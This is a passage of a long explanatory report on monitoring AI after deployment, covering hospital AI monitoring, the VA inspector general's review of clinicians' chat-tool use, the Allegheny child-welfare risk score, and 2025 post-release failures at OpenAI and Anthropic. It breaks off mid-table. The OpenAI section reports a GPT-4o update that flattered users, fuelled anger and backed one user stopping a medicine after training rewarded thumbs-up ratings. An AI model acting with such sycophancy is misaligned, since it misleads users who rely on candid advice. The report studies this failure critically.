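Some departments already monitor AI in routine care. Luis and colleagues describe how the Mayo Clinic in the United States combines daily, weekly and annual checks on how much staff use the software, how it fails, whether its data have drifted and what users think of it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff there have changed the rules that send images to the software, fixed technical faults and replaced a model. Faulty routing rules can cause failures even when the model is accurate, because the software can't find a bleed on a scan it never receives.

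*Clinical AI Beyond Development* is a scoping review, which maps research without calculating an overall effect. It found 18 relevant studies of clinical AI after development among 628 records, and only some of those studies involved live monitoring. The evidence from live monitoring came from high-income countries and mostly from radiology.

Several studies support combining different kinds of evidence. Kore and colleagues (2024) found clinically important changes in data without an obvious fall in overall performance. Rohren and colleagues (2025) used radiology reports to monitor false positives and linked them to the make of scanner and to flaws in the images. They also identified a probable case of automation bias. Thomas and colleagues (2023), who studied software for assessing skin lesions, combined second readings by consultants with a check on patients who came back. Checking returning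 patients can find a case that every earlier reader missed.

None of this shows that monitoring makes patients safer. El Arab and colleagues found a growing number of trials of clinical AI tools but very few comparable trials of monitoring systems. Such a trial might introduce scheduled reviews at some hospitals before others and compare how long faults lasted.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), by three of the same reviewers and other colleagues, examined 25 earlier reviews. The literature consistently recommended monitoring after launch but had few standards for when to act or what to do. The reviewers caution that many of these publications may draw on the same sources, so the repeated recommendation is weaker evidence than it appears. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), by Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, also called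 the evidence on monitoring methods sparse and heterogeneous.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that none of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments described formal clinician oversight after launch. The short article doesn't name the review behind this figure, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or defined oversight. Even if the count is right, it doesn't support the article's conclusion that oversight ends at launch, because a hospital may have a review committee that its researchers had no reason to mention.

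*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of 22 studies, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI. Some of the others may have checked it only once, before launch, so the share without recurring assessments is probably higher.

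## Chat tools at the Veterans Health Administration

A hospital can't assess the accuracy of AI-written notes unless it knows which notes an AI wrote. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, lacked this information when its clinicians began using general-purpose chat tools. VHA is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has an independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). On 14 October 2025, OIG began to examine how clinicians used the tools and whether VHA could detect mistakes.

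The inspectors interviewed leaders in VHA and VA's technology office, and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. A government shutdown interrupted them for about three weeks. They considered one finding too serious to hold until the full report, so they published it on 15 January in a short memorandum, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They finished their interviews on 2 February. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the full report, came out on 11 June.

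The inspectors spoke to leaders, so the two documents are better evidence of how VA managed the tools than of what happened in clinics. Neither describes a patient harmed by a chat tool's mistake, but VHA had no reliable way of finding such a patient.

### What clinicians used the tools for

VA gives staff two chat tools that they may use with patients' health information: VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician might paste in the transcript of an appointment, ask for a visit note, and copy the tool's draft into the patient's record.

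VA had no way to measure how often this happened. The inspectors found indirect evidence in an app that two VHA employees had made for sharing prompts, the instructions staff give to the tools. Staff had shared 135 prompts, and the inspectors classified 79 of them (59%) as clinical. Of these, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and 6 for other purposes.

The prompts show what staff wanted from the tools but not how often they used them. A prompt for visit notes counts once, whether one doctor tried it or 500 doctors use it every day. Staff who share prompts are probably also keener on the tools than their colleagues.

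Other figures are even less informative. Over 90 days, two VA discussion sites about AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools, and Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog article, suggests that they added these two numbers. The total would count anyone active on both sites twice, and joining a discussion about AI is different from using it to treat patients. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) puts the number of staff users at more than 50,000, but this includes several commercial products and all kinds of work.

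Comparing actual use with intended use would also have been difficult, because VA had not settled on an intended use. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". Yet VA ran regular presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for using VA GPT to write clinical documentation. VHA's guidance on appropriate clinical use was still a draft.

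VA did not centrally evaluate the tools' output either, so it had no baseline for detecting performance drift. Neither tool could search the web when the inspectors examined them, but VHA later reported that Copilot Chat could. The change may have made its answers better or worse.

The inspectors had no VA data on errors, so they cited a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documentation. The study found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, counting false or invented statements that the AI presented as fact. Of these hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of these omissions were major.

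Even these low rates can produce many errors, because each note has many sentences. If the hallucination rate is a share of sentences, 1,000 notes of 30 sentences each would contain about 200 major hallucinations (30,000 × 1.5% × 44%) before clinicians corrected them. The number at VA could be much higher or lower, because error rates depend on the model and the prompt.

### How errors disappeared from view

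VHA staff were already reporting near misses and medical errors through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the Defense Health Agency, part of the Department of Defense. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched the reports for any mention of AI and found none.

The search covered every kind of AI, and VA's 2025 inventory lists 367 uses, with health and medical uses the largest group, so it is hard to believe that AI had caused no problems. More likely, staff had not recognised AI's part in an event or had not written it down.

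In an invented example, a doctor asks a chat tool to summarise a patient's history, and the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The doctor doesn't notice and copies the summary into the record. A second doctor relies on it and prescribes penicillin, but a pharmacist remembers the patient and stops the prescription.

The pharmacist reports a near miss. The reporting form has no category for AI, so the patient-safety manager files the event as a medication error. VA does not label AI-written text, so an investigator who opens the record can't see that an AI wrote the summary, and VHA can't search for other AI-written summaries to check whether they also leave out allergies. VHA therefore learns nothing about the chat tool, even though the pharmacist and the manager both did their jobs.

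The AI lead at VHA's National Center for Patient Safety confirmed to the inspectors that a manager might categorise a report by its outcome and never identify the tool's role. "It's very tricky," the lead said. "We don't have the best answer yet."

The formula for airline reports therefore needs another term:

Reports that name the AI = errors × share noticed × share of those reported × share of reports that name the AI

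If clinicians notice 150 of the 200 major hallucinations, report 6 of them, and mention the AI in one report out of ten, VHA should expect only 0.6 reports that mention it, and a search would probably find none. Adding an AI category to the form could bring that number closer to 6, but it would not reveal the 50 errors that nobody noticed or the 144 that clinicians corrected without reporting.

The patient-safety centre might have spotted these gaps before VA introduced the tools, but it had little part in the rollout. VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff, and a small team working for VA's Chief AI Officer led VHA's work on AI through an informal collaboration. Neither team coordinated with the centre when introducing the chat tools. The centre's AI lead reported one meeting about AI with the VHA office that houses the institute, and further approaches did not lead to a joint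 working group.

In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the form's list of causes, but received no formal decision. The form belonged to both organisations, so VHA could not change it alone. In January, the inspectors concluded that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. In WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns*, Inspector General Cheryl Mason described each medical professional as "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem.

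### Under-reporting in other hospitals

VHA is probably not unusual. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), gives several reasons why hospitals miss AI-related events or attribute them to something else. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely see the AI. Staff may not know that a tool they use contains AI, or may trust it too much to suspect it. Software updates can also introduce new risks after staff have learned to watch for the old ones.

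ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance (ECRI, 2026). In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

ECRI doesn't explain in its announcement how it chose the respondents or how many people it invited. If they were a random sample, the 35% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but that wouldn't account for bias. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, and safety leaders may see fewer AI outputs than doctors and nurses do. The survey also can't provide an error rate, because someone who saw one wrong output counts the same as someone who saw a hundred.

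About a third of the respondents could not say whether they had encountered this safety problem, even though hospitals rely on them to know about such problems.

ECRI published the survey in August 2026 to announce an expansion of its Problem Reporting Network, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the lack of data. Health workers have used the network since 1972 to report problems with medical devices, confidentially and free of charge. It now also accepts reports of suspected AI errors, including near misses. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they alert manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators.

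A network like this could connect reports of the same fault from several hospitals, each of which had seen it only once. But in the penicillin example, the pharmacist would have had no reason to send ECRI a report about AI. ECRI also can't switch off a hospital's tool, so it can supplement an internal review but not replace it.

### Why the scribe had safeguards and the chat tools did not

VA was already applying stricter rules to Ambient AI Scribe, an AI tool that did similar work. It listens to appointments and drafts notes for the patient's record. VA classed it as "high-impact" under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies.

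AI is high-impact under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. Examples include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who use it and arrange human oversight. It must also offer people a way to appeal, where appropriate, and consult users and the public. The agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements and has no waiver.

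VA did not put VA GPT or Copilot Chat in this class. All of these safeguards therefore applied if a doctor drafted a visit note with the scribe, but none were compulsory if the doctor pasted a transcript of the same appointment into Copilot Chat.

The VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and considered users responsible for what they did with the results. They told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they thought impractical. This view has some merit, because doctors have long looked things up online without an impact assessment, and a general-purpose tool has too many possible uses to test them all. *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (Smith, 2026) reports that the VA replied to the January memorandum by saying that AI only supports staff, who remain responsible for clinical decisions.

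The inspectors called the comparison between chat tools and search engines flawed. A search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text. A doctor can judge where a web page came from, but an omission in a summary is harder to spot. The doctor has to check the original record to find it, which takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

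The stronger argument for VA is that the AI's draft may not be the "principal basis" for anything if a clinician reads, corrects and signs every note. The inspectors reasoned similarly about their own use of Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They checked the results against the sources and said this use was not high-impact because they did not base decisions mainly on AI.

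But clinicians also review the scribe's drafts, and VA still classed the scribe as high-impact. Under OMB's memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. VA seems to have classified each product by its intended use, whereas the inspectors looked at how staff used it. The inspectors needed only a list of prompts and the class VA had given each tool to find the mismatch, not incident reports or accuracy figures.

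One VA leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". OMB did tell agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but it also required them to manage AI in proportion to its risks and to have trained, accountable officials assess and accept those risks. Leaving risk management to each doctor who uses a chat tool doesn't obviously meet that requirement.

Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team introducing a general-purpose tool define a range of uses and assess the tool's safety across that range. Drafting notes and summarising care accounted for 73 of the 79 clinical prompts, so VA could have covered most of what staff were sharing by testing those two uses.

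The scribe's safeguards don't prove that it works well. VA's press secretary told Military Times that VA continuously monitors high-impact AI and stops any use that can't be made compliant. In Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026), Jon Retzer of the charity Disabled American Veterans responds that the public inventory offers little insight into how VA monitors these systems or what happens when something goes wrong. Clinicians are at least supposed to ask patients before using the scribe, so a patient who later finds a mistake in the record has some reason to suspect the AI.

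### What a working channel needs

Joyce and colleagues drew on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators. They recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, listing its purpose, intended users, conditions of use and the person accountable for it. They also recommend adding an AI flag to safety reports, having someone with AI expertise help assess the flagged events, and sending serious events to senior leaders. They say the hospital also needs a plan for pausing or withdrawing a tool, including how staff will do the work without it.

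Duke Health, the university's health system, has built much of this into its existing reporting system. If its staff flagged the penicillin near miss, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team would join the usual safety review. They would work with the tool's two named owners, one responsible for its clinical use and one for the model. The clinical reviewer would record the severity, cause and remedy, even though nobody was harmed.

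Duke Health also tracks AI-related events by severity, tool and location, so a missing allergy at each of three clinics could appear as one pattern. It adjusts the counts so they can be compared. VHA could not have adjusted its counts for how much clinicians used the chat tools, because it couldn't measure that.

Joyce and colleagues, who include one of the system's managers, describe the system but don't report how many events the flag has identified or whether patients are safer. The flag also depends on staff knowing that AI was involved, so the pharmacist would still need a label on the summary.

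Labels would also let a hospital look for errors without waiting for reports. Suppose clinicians at one hospital sign 20,000 notes a month, 1,000 of them drafted with a chat tool, and serious errors remain in 5% of the AI-drafted notes and 1% of the others. If reviewers check 200 random notes from all 20,000, they should find two or three serious errors, but they would have no way to connect any of them to the tool. If the AI-drafted notes are labelled, reviewers can check 200 of those and 200 others. They should find about 10 serious errors in the first group and 2 in the second, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

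Some of this advice was available before the inspectors began. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits VHA's medical facilities, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to record AI-related near misses in their existing incident systems and to share them confidentially with an independent body that removes the hospital's identity. It also advises monitoring tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that only help with documentation, which need periodic checks. This partly supports VA's wish for lighter rules, but VA had no periodic checks of the chat tools' output. The two kinds of tool are also hard to separate, because the next doctor may base a prescription on the documentation.

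The guidance is voluntary. So is the certification that the Joint Commission has since introduced for hospitals and health systems, according to 24x7.

### VHA's response

The inspectors recommended that VHA define the permitted clinical uses of chat tools and who oversees them, evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to them, and include AI in its patient-safety programmes, with training for staff. On 19 May 2026, VHA agreed to the first recommendation in principle and to the other two in full. It set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the January memorandum.

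| What a channel needs | What the inspectors found | What VHA has done or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of uses | A VA-wide inventory, but no settled list of clinical uses for the chat tools | Guidance on clinical use, and an updated list of tools |
| AI flag on reports | None | An AI category in a coming update of the reporting system |
| Expert triage | An AI lead at the patient-safety centre, with little contact with the AI teams | Patient-safety staff on an AI assessment subcommittee |
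| Escalation | No formal mechanism | Progress reports to the head of VHA, but no stated route for serious events |
| Power to pause | Rules for stopping high-impact AI, which did not cover the chat tools | Controls to enforce the guidance, but no stated procedure for pausing a tool |

VHA acted on some of this soon after the January memorandum. It added the patient-safety centre to the subcommittee, and the centre has since supplied safety information for new AI products. The centre also plans to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events, and to consider AI when it investigates the causes of incidents.

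VHA also promised ongoing monitoring and "transparency mechanisms", but did not say whether these include labels on AI-written notes. The guidance will set penalties for inappropriate use. A doctor who used a chat tool in a way the guidance forbids would have a good reason not to report a near miss, unless VHA protects people who report, as airlines do.

The people in charge have changed since the review. Bureaucracy Times reported that VA's chief technology and AI officer announced his departure in March. John Bartrum, who signed VHA's response as its head, resigned in July, and FedScoop reported that John Figueroa had taken over as acting head. Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to reassign responsibility whenever someone leaves. VHA gave most of the work to committees, which will remain when an official leaves, but its plan does not name a person responsible for finishing each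 task.

*VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that VA was seeking a department-wide contract for the scribe. If clinicians switch from the chat tools to the scribe, more AI-written notes will come from a tool that VA must monitor. VHA can measure the switch only if it can count the notes that clinicians still write with the chat tools.

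## Risk scores and actual screening decisions in Allegheny County

VHA had no record of which notes its chat tools had drafted. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, kept better records of an older AI system, so researchers could compare the system's output with what staff decided in each case. Since August 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to give a risk score to reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Staff consider the score when they decide whether to investigate the family. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page from the county's Department of Human Services, describes it as the first tool of its kind in child welfare.

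An unnecessary investigation can traumatise a family, and a mistaken decision not to investigate can leave a child in danger.

### When staff see the score

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how staff handle a report. A call screener gathers information, judges the danger to the children and recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The screener runs the tool only after making this recommendation, then passes the report and its score to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

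The first version of the tool, which the county used until late 2018, contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened the report in. The models used county records, including those on past contact with child welfare, criminal history, behavioural health and public benefits. Each model gave every child in the report a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score.

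Scores of 15 or more counted as high risk. If any child's foster-care score reached 18, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still screen it out but had to document the reasons. The second version of the tool stopped predicting new reports and added a default of screening out low-risk reports, which supervisors can also override.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the county's stated purpose for the tool was to help staff identify high-risk cases when the call itself left the risk unclear. Staff were not supposed to follow the score every time, so a high rate of agreement with it was not the goal.

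### A fault in the live system

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs. Database queries were returning zeros where the records contained other values, so a family with a long history could appear to have none.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study whether staff followed wrong scores. They compared the scores staff had seen with scores recalculated from corrected data. Their data ran from January 2015, before the launch, to December 2017. They excluded reports without a score, reports the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

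Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed scores were too low and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores were. Staff had apparently noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

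Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports displayed as mandatory screen-ins and 57% of those wrongly flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues interpreted the difference as a sign that people could recognise a wrong flag.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers reanalysed the fault with slightly different data and were more cautious (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They found only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. With so few, a rate of 57% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could easily be chance. They also estimated that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for these reports as for similar ones with no flag (p = 0.02, which missed their threshold of 0.01). Staff may therefore have partly discounted the mistaken flags and still investigated more families than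 they would have without them.

Reports with scores that were too low because of the fault seem to have been riskier than other reports with the same corrected score, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment.

Staff could correct the scores partly because they still had the original records and the details of the call. Many had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later would do as well. As experienced screeners leave, the county would need to repeat the comparison to find out.

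### What accuracy alone would have missed

A standard accuracy test would have used corrected historical records, so it would have measured how well the model worked with correct inputs. The fault was in the live system, and finding it required comparing the displayed scores with recalculated ones. The county and the researchers could not reproduce the fault afterwards, so they could not have studied its effects without a record of the displayed scores.

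Even an accuracy test of the live scores would not have shown what staff did with them. Reviewers might have concluded that the county had overlooked many high-risk children, when staff had investigated a large share of them despite their low scores. Each of these corrections resembles a near miss, but reviewers could find it without anyone having filed a report, because the records contained both the score and the decision to investigate.

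The count of overrides also depends on whether a study uses displayed or corrected scores. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores and found that supervisors had screened out 21.0% of children marked as mandatory screen-ins, but some of these children had no flag on the screen for a supervisor to override. The 2020 study used the displayed flags and found that staff screened out 34% of flagged reports. The two studies also covered different periods and counted children and reports respectively, so the difference between their figures does not show that the override rate changed.

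### Racial disparities in scores and decisions

Cheng and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, with every child who scored at least 15 being investigated. The county says the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it, but critics worried that the county might one day automate the decisions to save money.

After the study, the county sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations and got these results for cases where staff had a choice:

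| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Under the hypothetical policy, the county would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children overall, compared with the 47% that staff investigated. The cut-off could therefore explain some of the larger gap. But the gap would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the children marked as mandatory screen-ins, who made up about 27% of the total. Fogliato and colleagues kept the overall investigation rate the same and again found a larger gap for the tool alone, about 15 points compared with 9 for staff.

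To find out why, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool overestimated risk for families with a long record of public services and underestimated it for those who used private ones. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already incarcerated. The screener wanted to screen the report out because an investigation would not have helped. Some screeners also allowed for racial bias among the people who report families, although others said they did not consider race.

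These results do not show that the tool made the county's decisions fairer. The gap in staff decisions barely changed after the launch, and Fogliato and colleagues also found no effect. The county had claimed that the tool reduced racial disparities in the rate of case openings, which come after screening. Cheng and colleagues objected that there was no comparison group, because the county had introduced the tool everywhere at once, and that other policies were changing at the same time.

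*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The effect may differ in agencies that serve different families or have different workers or training.

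A gap in investigation rates also does not prove unfair treatment, because the children in one group may face more danger. But critics also object to the tool on other grounds. According to a MacArthur Foundation summary, an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that technical choices in the tool amounted to policy decisions. For example, the tool could raise a person's risk because of someone associated with them, and families had no way to amend past data.

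### A decision log

Other organisations could make similar comparisons if they logged each decision when it happened. The Allegheny studies suggest what the log should contain:

| What to record | What reviewers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The score and recommendation as displayed, and the model version | Whether the live system worked, and how often staff overrode it |
| The worker's own recommendation before seeing the score | Whether the score changed anyone's mind |
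| The final decision and who made it | Which recommendations staff followed |
| The reason for any override | What information the tool lacks |
| The later outcome, with its date | Whether the decision seems to have been right |

What screeners recommended before seeing the flag helps reviewers interpret a low override rate. Suppose staff investigate 90 of 100 flagged reports. If screeners had already recommended investigating 85 of them, staff and the tool mostly agreed. If screeners had recommended investigating only 50, the flag may have changed about 40 decisions, and reviewers should read those cases for signs that staff deferred to the tool.

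Agreement can also occur when workers ignore the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too much on history and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. An organisation that found this pattern could spend more review time on extreme scores, which are more likely to influence caseworkers.

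Reviewers then have to compare the log with the tool's stated purpose. In Allegheny, the score was meant to help with unclear calls, so screeners could also record whether each call gave them enough information to decide. If the score mostly changed decisions about calls that were already clear, staff would be using it outside its stated purpose, even if its predictions were accurate.

The log also needs fixed rules for counting. The data behind the first disparity study sometimes gave one child several identities and included reports that the county would have excluded. Correcting these errors cut the number of entries after the launch from 51,750 to 35,697. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff who used it (51.0% compared with 46.5%), but in the corrected one it was slightly less accurate (48.4% compared with 50.4%). An apparent rise of about 10 percentage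 points in investigations after the launch disappeared. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The main finding about race held, but a county that had relied on the first accuracy figures might have given the tool more authority without good reason.

### Outcomes the county cannot see

Even a complete log has gaps, because the county can't know what it would have found in families it didn't investigate. In a hypothetical example, the tool recommends investigating 1,000 families. Staff investigate 600 and find that 240 of them (40%) need services. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 needed services, so the tool could have been right about anywhere from 24% of the 1,000 families, if none of the 400 did, to 64%, if all of them did. Staff probably screened out the less worrying cases, which would put the true figure below 40%, but the county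 can't confirm this from the log.

The county could investigate a random sample of the families it would normally screen out. This would narrow the range, but it would subject families to investigations that staff considered unnecessary. A less intrusive option is a blind second reading of a sample of the screened-out reports, as in radiology. The second screener would know no more about the family than the first did, so this would check the first screener's judgement but would not reveal what happened to the child.

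Hospital records cover children whether or not the county investigated them. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which children who scored higher on the tool's second version had more hospital stays for injuries. This is some evidence that the score relates to harm, but most of what worries screeners, such as an empty fridge or a child left alone, will not lead to a hospital stay.

The outcomes in the county's records are imperfect measures of harm. Some screeners told Cheng and colleagues that divorced parents report each other in retaliation, and that children can enter foster care after a family conflict without any abuse. Investigations also affect the outcomes, much as treatment affects outcomes after sepsis alerts. Services may prevent harm, but contact with the agency makes removal more likely because, as one caseworker put it, "we're the only ones that can remove the children."

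Screeners were also mainly judging whether a child was safe at the time, not whether the child would be in foster care two years later. A screener who correctly decided that a child was in no immediate danger would count as wrong if the child entered foster care the following year.

The county has described the score in different ways. Allegheny County (2019) described it as the likelihood of a later foster care placement, and an older Allegheny County DHS web page referred to "future involvement in child welfare". The current page describes the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". If the model still predicts foster care placement, the current description is misleading, and a supervisor who reads a score of 18 as a high risk of harm may be more reluctant to override it.

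### The tool's status in 2026

In October 2026, the county still described the tool as in use. The latest evaluation named on the Allegheny County DHS page was an April 2019 impact evaluation, which used data from 2016 to 2018. The county replaced the first version of the tool in late 2018, so the evaluation cannot show how staff use the current version. The main studies of overrides are also about the first version.

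ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that Robin Frank, a family lawyer, complained to the US Department of Justice about the tool on behalf of the Hackney family, alleging unlawful disability discrimination. She filed or assisted with similar complaints for two other families, involving mental health conditions and addiction.

The county told the Associated Press that data related to disabilities "is predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need additional support, according to Reason's *Child Welfare Algorithm May Unfairly Target Disabled Parents, Complaints to DOJ Allege*. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because if agencies have removed children from disabled parents too readily, disability will predict removal partly for that reason.

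In January 2023, a county spokesman said the agency had not heard from the Justice Department (WESA, 2023). *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article from a campaigning organisation, claims that a federal inquiry has been open since 2022 without public findings. But the ABA Journal reports only that the department was considering a formal investigation, so it is unclear whether one ever began.

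## Quality failures found after release at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers rarely learn what happens to the people who use their chatbots, whereas Allegheny County could look up what later happened to many of the children its tool had scored. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore depend on tests before release and on users' feedback afterwards. In 2025 each company released changes that made its product worse, although its own tests had mostly looked good.

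Both companies published unusually frank accounts of what happened, but each company chose what to disclose about its own mistakes. OpenAI gave almost no figures, and outsiders cannot check either account against the internal records.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4o and had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was too eager to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde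 más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives in every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI said in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

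### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Before a release, it runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions, and safety tests, which mainly check for misuse by malicious users. Experienced staff also do "vibe checks", talking to the model to judge how it behaves. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

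The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but had no release test for it.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had an entire section on the subject. OpenAI had defined the behaviour it intended but did not measure whether the update complied with it.

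The update had good results, and the company released it even though a few testers had misgivings. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up rating that OpenAI had used in training. In an invented example, users rate 10,000 answers from each version. Both versions get 80% approval on 9,000 ordinary requests. On the other 1,000, which are about personal decisions, users approve of 60% of the old version's candid answers and 80% of the new version's flattering ones. Overall approval rises from 78% to 80%, so the flattery looks like an improvement, and a larger test would only make OpenAI more confident in that wrong conclusion.

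Reading a sample of the conversations about personal decisions might have revealed the problem, but OpenAI would have needed to know that these conversations mattered. It later acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Regularly comparing intended and actual use could have directed the testers to those conversations.

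OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of updates. Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April release, but OpenAI did not say who would make that decision or how serious the doubts would have to be.

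### Three faults in the service behind Claude

Anthropic's problems began after a model was in use. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent and persistent, and in late August the company opened an investigation that found three separate faults. Anthropic described them on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

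| Fault | What went wrong | Started | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Servers sometimes chose unsuitable text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
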